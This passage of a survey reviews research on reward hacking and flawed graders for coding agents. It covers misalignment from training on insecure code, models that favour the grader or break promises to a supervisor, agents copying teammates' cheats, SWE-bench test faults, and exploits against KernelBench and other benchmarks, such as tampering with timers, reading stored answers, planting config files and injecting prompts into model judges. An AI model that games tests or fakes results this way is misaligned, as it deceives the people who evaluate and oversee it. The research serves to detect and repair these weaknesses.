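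A model taught good values beforehand still needs a sound grader. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded these models and the original for cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. These models still cheated less than the original on simple writing tasks, so some of the earlier training survived.

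### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues examined whether such remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to particular contexts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a system prompt to request answers formatted as a piece of Python text, 25.0% were misaligned. The questions were the same and unrelated to programming, but the format resembled the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

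Training on good examples afterwards had a similar but much weaker result. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but with the coding format it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, most of these models almost never gave their name as Hitler, whereas models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the models trained with it gave that name nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often had this effect.

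These experiments used supervised training on examples, while Anthropic's model learned by reinforcement from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. Both differences seem to weaken the effect. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions when the inoculation prompt was restored, 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The effect may be smaller in production training, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

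Researchers have proposed refinements. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small set of examples, under other prompts, that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a removable set of weights that produces the unwanted behaviour during training. Its basic version strongly suppressed that behaviour, but the model also retained less of what it was supposed to learn.

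### Working for the grader

A model could also learn to do whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly like a helpful one as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

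The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference. The measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the alternative),

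where R is how often the copy uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users. The documents must set the two against each other because a model that reads only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

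They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership grew during training. Its preference between users and leadership changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

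Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of the o3 run | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

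The late model was already breaking the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents. The main change was that believing honesty would be rewarded made it keep the promise.

Models trained to cheat on tests showed the same tendency more strongly. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two base models to cheat without making them broadly misaligned, so it appears that a model can become more attentive to its grader without that wider change.

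The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the model was not the o3 that OpenAI released. Some related evidence comes from commercial models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These observations show attention to graders, not the much broader misbehaviour seen in Anthropic's experiment. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards for rule-breaking may have contributed to recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke rules they knew, but they did not test this.

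### Agents that copy a teammate's shortcut

An agent can also pick up a shortcut without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

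The rates below come from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record says an audit later reversed the acceptance | 68% |
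| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why the same code spread less when the label changed. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. The sentence about acceptance had a large effect by itself. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading it.

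Cheating carried over to a second problem, even though its record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on staying in the same conversation.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one planted cheater was enough for cheating to start spreading. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

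Most of the evidence comes from one model, which accounted for 16,129 of the agents, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models may rank differently elsewhere, since Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5. The tasks were also unusual because honest work could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It remains unknown how often a cheat would arise and spread among agents in everyday use.

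Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to warn their teammates before then. The experiments did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

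## SWE-bench: unit tests checked against engineers and maintainers

Vaid's advice to label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests depends on the quality of those tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has used hidden tests since 2023. Engineers who later checked its results found that the tests reject some correct fixes and accept some incorrect ones.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

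Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but does not see the tests. When the agent finishes, the grader applies its changes and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the agent has solved the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent has broken something else. For the login bug described earlier, a fail-to-pass test would try an empty password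 and a pass-to-pass test would try a correct one. The agent must pass every test in both groups to get any credit. These checks are reliable only if the agent has not tampered with the results or looked up the published fix.

A typical task has about 51 tests for existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The developer who wrote that test usually had a particular fix in mind, which can make the test too strict. For example, it may call a new function by the name the developer chose, so an equally good fix that uses a different name fails. The test can also be too lenient. The developer may have left out a case that the human fix obviously handles, so a fix that gets this case wrong passes.

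### The 2024 review

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large check of the tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen problems, with three developers separately reviewing each one. They rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the issue description was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any problem that at least one developer rated 2 or higher on either fault.

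By this standard, 38.3% of the problems had overly vague descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. In one example, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see.

OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the problems in all, which left about 540. It chose 500 of these, including as many of the longer tasks as it could, and called the result SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

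The review paid much less attention to lenient tests, which accept bad work. Developers could report these only in a free-text comment, but they had a four-point scale for tests that reject good work. OpenAI's main concern at the time was that SWE-bench underestimated what models could do.

### How 59.4% becomes 16%

Some unfair tests survived. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They judged strictly to get an upper bound, and estimated from the result that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

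OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a higher figure. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model struggled with. The table converts the percentage into approximate numbers of problems.

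| Fault | Share of the 138 audited | Problems | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Over-broad tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

Some of the other 362 problems may also be flawed, so 16% is closer to a minimum than an estimate. But the flaw rate among those 362 is probably much lower than 59%, since o3 regularly passed their tests.

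An over-strict test enforces a detail of the human fix that the task does not call for. One example comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a project's classes. The issue asks for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes programmers add to specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix included a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the test file fails to load and the grader rejects the fix without checking any diagrams. A fair test would check the diagrams, or the task would have to state the name.

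An over-broad test checks for work that the task description leaves out. In sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x that satisfy xⁿ ≡ a (mod p). The task description is an issue about the function missing the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested change correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Benchmark builders could repair the task by describing all three issues or removing the extra tests. OpenAI later renamed this category "underspecified prompts", which puts the fault in the description.

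All of these problems had passed the 2024 review. Reviewers may have missed the faults or rated them as minor, and minor faults did not exclude a problem. OpenAI also had better evidence in 2026 about which problems might be faulty. In August 2024 the best agents solved about 20% of the original SWE-bench, so a failure was weak evidence of a fault in the task. By early 2026 the best score on the Verified set was 80.9%, and the few problems that strong models still failed were the obvious ones to inspect.

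OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so the 82 flawed problems may not all be impossible. If they were, no agent could score above 83.6%, and the slow rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, might reflect the limits of the benchmark more than those of the models.

### Memorised fixes

Models may also have memorized the published fixes during training, which inflates scores just as looking them up does. Memory helps most with over-strict tests, since the model may recall a detail that the description leaves out. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

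OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns for each. All three models reproduced specific details of some fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recalled the changed line and its line number. These examples show that the models had seen some of the fixes, but OpenAI published only a few of the clearest ones and no overall rate, so it is unclear how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

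Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to prevent both memorisation and unfair tests. The team, at the data company Scale AI, took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which they expected to discourage companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. The private code may simply be harder, so this gap cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. When OpenAI repeated its questioning on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation, and no model could recite a complete fix.

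### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

To make the tests fairer, Deng and colleagues had people write a list of requirements for every task. Each task names any function or class that its tests call, which is the fix the pylint problem needed. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

Many faults remained. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited the tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined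 each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

The two reviews found the same broad kinds of fault, and they agreed in 74% of cases on the categories the agents had flagged. Engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task. The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested work. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review.

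One possible reason is that overly lenient tests are harder to spot. A reviewer can find an overly strict test by asking why a sensible attempt failed, but a lenient test lets the bad attempt pass, so the reviewer has to think of something the test left out. The true number may also be higher than the engineers' figure, because they saw only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) presents a repaired version of the benchmark. In the main expert review, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that the team's audits had flagged. Their rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that the human fix adds and a hidden test checks, without revealing how to program it. They did not change tests to match the instructions, and they generally removed a task if its tests were at fault.

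A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then checked each of their repairs by trying to solve the task from the new instructions alone. The repair was accepted only if the resulting code passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than asking a reviewer whether the instructions look clear, because a reviewer who knows the answer can easily overlook a missing detail.

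In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test included an application whose name the program could not read, and required it to appear as "Sample". Agents reported "Sample.app", because nothing told them to drop the ending, and every attempt failed. Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the original benchmark, leaving 642 tasks in the final version. The 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because just over half of the changed tasks had faults mainly in the grading software or its environment. On some tasks, for example, the grader had run a project's entire test suite, and fixing this removed failures caused by running out of time or memory.

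Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks. This suggests that few unfair rejections remain, although clearer instructions also make some tasks easier. It does not show that the accepted fixes are correct. The engineers wrote almost no new tests. They found 34 tasks with insufficient tests, removed 33 of those tasks and added one check to the other.

### Tests that check too little

*SWE-bench Verified* has the same weakness, as one Django problem shows. The task changes `escape()`, a function that makes special characters safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to handle the text that `escape()` produces. According to *Probe to Generate* (2026), the developer's test checks only the output of `escape()`, so a fix that omits the matching change to `urlize()` passes.

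Some wrong fixes pass because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They ran all of each project's tests on the passing fixes of three agents. On average, 7.8% of the fixes failed, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points. Running every test is easy, but it catches only mistakes that a developer has already written a test for.

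To find others, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that distinguish an agent's fix from the human one. They found that 29.6% of the passing fixes behaved differently from the human fix. Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, so they examined 77 of these fixes by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, often because the issue lacked the detail needed to determine which behaviour was right. They estimated that about 11% of all passing fixes were wrong.

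Another sympy fix was one of the clear errors. The library failed to create geometric points in a certain mode because it misidentified ordinary coordinates as imaginary numbers. An agent turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but the library also accepted points it should have rejected.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests in advance. They had a language model produce plausible but wrong versions of the human fix, then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 fixes from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

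Stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 problems required details specific to the human fix, so they corrected them by hand. One of their own examples is arguably too strict. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program, and 25 fixes failed a new test because they could not handle a password stored as a number instead of text. The human fix converts such passwords, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is only about changing how passwords are passed.

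Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, tried to guard against this by starting from the task description. An AI agent reads a passing fix, looks for a stated or implied requirement that it may violate, and writes a test for that requirement. The human fix has to pass the new test. A second AI agent then decides, without using the human fix as a guide, whether the description calls for the tested behaviour. The method rejected 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on the original SWE-Bench Pro, which lowered the model's Pro score from 51.4% to 36.4%.

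The estimates for SWE-bench Verified vary with the agents and with what counts as wrong.

| How researchers checked the passing fixes | Fixes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ran all of each project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 from 3 agents | 7.8% |
| Compared with the human fix, then reviewed a sample (Wang and colleagues) | The same 877 | About 11% |
| Added tests that catch wrong versions of the human fix (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |
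| Added tests of requirements in the task description (Yao and colleagues) | 805 from one model | 7.6% |

The higher rate on SWE-Bench Pro is plausible, because its tasks are larger and a fix can fall short of their written requirements in more ways. The rate is also far above the share of tasks for which OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main fault. The first figure is a share of passing attempts and the second a share of tasks, and a language model made the final judgement in *TestJack*. Even so, the engineers may well have missed many lenient tests.

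When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers instead of adapted from old pull requests. That should help with memorised fixes and mismatched descriptions, but the tests may still not be thorough. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the attempts that passed the tests in DeepSWE, one such benchmark whose tasks and tests were written from scratch.

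### What maintainers would merge

A fix can fully resolve an issue and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written fixes to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each fix or ask for changes.

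METR did not tell the maintainers who wrote each fix. It mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Part of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since on average they rated the human fixes about 90% of the way to acceptable.

METR used the 68% as a baseline, so a model whose fixes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores from the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

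Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a fix: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The Decoder's report on the study emphasised that many rejections were for functional errors. Fixes rejected for that reason are ordinary false positives, because the tests are supposed to catch such errors. Rejections for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions are different, because the tests were never meant to check for either. The FrontierCode benchmark is designed to grade such qualities directly.

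The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing fixes failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in code quality.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about quality. The study covers three projects, one benchmark and one set of agent software, and newer models may do better.

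The review was also somewhat artificial. Maintainers could not run the automated checks they normally use, though METR told them the fixes had passed tests. They may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap larger. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. There was some sign that scores from maintainers were also improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

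### Why OpenAI and METR found different rates of unfair rejection

METR's maintainers also looked at 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the tests. They found a fix worth merging for only one of the 27 issues covered (3.7%). METR took this to support its assumption that maintainers would reject everything the tests reject. OpenAI, meanwhile, had found that most of the problems it audited had tests that could reject correct solutions.

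Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations chose what to examine. OpenAI started with the problems that o3 repeatedly failed, where unfair tests are most likely. METR did not choose its 31 fixes at random; they came from a pilot and a later check. They also covered only three projects, which did not include pylint, sympy or Django, the sources of the problems described above. Even with a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%.

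OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular fix that had failed. These judgements can differ because a fix that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, and a fix that works may still be too untidy to merge.

Given these differences, the two results need not conflict, as a rough calculation with guessed fractions shows. Suppose a third of the issues that an agent fails have unfair tests, half of its fixes for those issues work, and maintainers would merge half of the working ones. Maintainers would then find a wrongly rejected fix for about 8% of the failed issues, or about two out of 27, compared with the one that METR found.

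Neither sample measures the overall share of good fixes that SWE-bench Verified rejects. That share matters more for agents with higher scores, because they fail fewer problems. When GPT-4o scored 33.2%, it failed 334 problems, and the 82 that OpenAI found flawed could account for at most a quarter of them. An agent that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, and the same 82 could account for most of them.

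## BenchJack and KernelBench: attacking graders in order to repair them

The SWE-bench reviews examined whether tests check the right behaviour. But even a well-written test can pass wrong work if the agent can change what the test reads. For example, if a script reads its verdict from a results file, an agent that writes "passed" in that file will always pass. This can happen whenever the agent and the grader share an environment.

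### How KernelBench measures speed

*KernelBench* (2025) tests whether a model can write faster versions of kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips. Its 250 problems range from single operations, such as multiplying matrices, to whole neural networks. There is no answer key. The grader runs the model's kernel and the standard version from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and compares their outputs. It then times both over repeated runs:

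speedup = time of the PyTorch version / time of the model's kernel.

The model's code runs alongside the grader and can affect every part of this measurement. It can tamper with the clock so that its own run seems to take no time, or slow down the PyTorch version. It can also return the right answer without calculating it. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers at Stanford, describes kernels that do nothing but are marked correct, because the grader looks for their answer in the same place in memory where the PyTorch version has just left its own.

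In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company then admitted that its system had sometimes escaped the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the grader. Sakana's researchers later built robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark designed to test kernels under more varied conditions (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*).

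Running the two versions in separate processes stops a kernel from picking up the other version's answer, and moving the clock out of its reach protects the timing. Checking the reported time against the hardware's maximum speed can catch cheating even when the trick is unknown. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision in question, so a kernel that does them all can't finish in less than about 0.14 milliseconds. This check catches only impossible results, so a false but plausible speedup gets through. The Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits kept appearing after it patched the old ones, and it advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel themselves.

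The same weaknesses matter in training. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained on 180 KernelBench problems, reports that a model could earn reward by copying the PyTorch version instead of writing a kernel. The developers added strict rules to reject such copies.

A kernel can also exploit the choice of test inputs without touching the grader. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for fast kernels without telling them to look for loopholes. One problem is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equals the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374×. To fix this, the researchers repeat the correctness test on hidden inputs,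 made by multiplying the original numbers by 3, 0.01 or −1. They kept the shape of the data the same because tuning a kernel to a known shape is legitimate.

With these and other changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that fall came from a common hardware setting that makes the PyTorch version faster, which Zhang and colleagues also switched on and which has nothing to do with shortcuts. On the middle level of difficulty, the setting alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs then cut it only to 0.85×. The hidden inputs mattered more on the simplest problems, where they lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×. Some of the kernels that failed on the hidden inputs may also have contained honest numerical mistakes.

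### Ten benchmarks, eight kinds of flaw

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for weaknesses of this kind in ten popular agent benchmarks. They first reviewed past incidents and sorted the flaws behind them into eight classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or even a process | Grade outside the agent's environment |
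| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the answers in a file or online | Keep answers off the agent's system and limit its internet access |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as if it were code | Read the agent's answer only as data |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that a model judge follows | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check the judge with rules |
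| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected words somewhere | Require an exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task, or skips a check | Confirm that an empty answer fails every task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes a report or score that the agent could have written | Protect the grading files and verify them before use |
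| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Remove those powers |

The team then built BenchJack, an auditing system that runs on a coding agent, in this case Claude Code. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code to find where a tested agent's output enters the grader, then searches for each of the eight flaws. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point and may rely only on information and actions available to an agent in an ordinary run. If the program gets a perfect score, that confirms the suspected flaw is real, which can otherwise take a long time to work out.

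BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection. BenchJack's program passed every task in one part of it but less than 90% overall. Most flaws affected either a single task or all the tasks in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how exposed a benchmark is. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output were the flaws that most often let BenchJack pass nearly every task.

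SWE-bench Verified's grader undoes edits to the test files, as CAISI found, but Wang and colleagues point out that it restores only a fixed list of files. An agent's fix can add a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically, and that file can change the reported results without changing the tests. One repair is to copy only the expected source files into a fresh environment, so that the extra file never reaches the tests.

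BenchJack also got a near-perfect score on SkillsBench, whose builders accept a task only after its reference solution passes. This check confirms that honest work can pass, but it doesn't test whether a program that does no work can pass too.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist was a manual forerunner of the Berkeley audit. Zhu, Jin and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 paper that described the do-nothing program on τ-bench. The checklist covers task validity, meaning that only an agent with the relevant skill can solve the task, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows that the agent solved it. Using it, they found benchmark scores that overstated performance by up to 100%. Some of the same researchers then used it to repair their own benchmark, on which agents had overwhelmed servers instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, as Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe in *CVE-Bench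 v2.0*.

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into a checklist of 30 questions. For each thing the grader reads, for example, reviewers consider what would happen if the agent controlled it. BenchJack automates this review, which a person would otherwise have to repeat for every new benchmark and revision.

### Patching and attacking again

The Berkeley team then gave BenchJack's findings to a second coding agent and had it patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it often succeeded with a different exploit, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a collection of 89 command-line tasks, remained highly vulnerable.

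The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena (which tests web browsing) and OSWorld (which tests the use of desktop programs). After three rounds of patching and renewed attack, BenchJack could pass fewer than 10% of the tasks on each without doing the work, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design. The benchmarks that held up kept the agent's environment well isolated, scored work with exact checks and read the agent's output in a fixed format. When the agent and the grader ran in the same process, the agent could get around almost any patch. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing ten benchmarks after the results were known. The benchmarks also don't divide cleanly into good and bad designs, since BenchJack's first exploit on SWE-bench Pro relied on poor isolation.

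### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

A grader that rejects everything cannot be gamed, so a repair cannot be judged by the rate of successful attacks alone. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) added a check that honest work still passes.

The researchers first measured how common hackable tasks are. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models could not see the graders' code. A model judge separated exploits from honest solutions, and 323 tasks, or 16%, were hackable. The researchers checked 49 of these by hand and found no errors. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had released the underlying 3,632 hack transcripts in April, in *Terminal Wrench*, and counted 331 hackable tasks at that time.

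In 62% of those transcripts, the agent wrote something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Replacing system programs or reading the answers was much less common. Isolation alone would therefore leave many of these tasks hackable, because submissions with no real logic would still pass. A model monitor caught fewer of the hacks when the researchers removed the agents' commentary from the transcripts.

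In one task, agents had to set up a virtual screen that could show three resolutions. They found three ways to fake it: empty software packages, a dummy process with the right name, and a replacement for the display tool that just printed the three resolutions. Patching any one of these would leave the other two. A grader that took a screenshot at each resolution would be harder to fool than one that reads what a program reports.

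The hacker-fixer loop repairs such tasks with three agents:

- The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts per round and can see why its earlier attempts failed.
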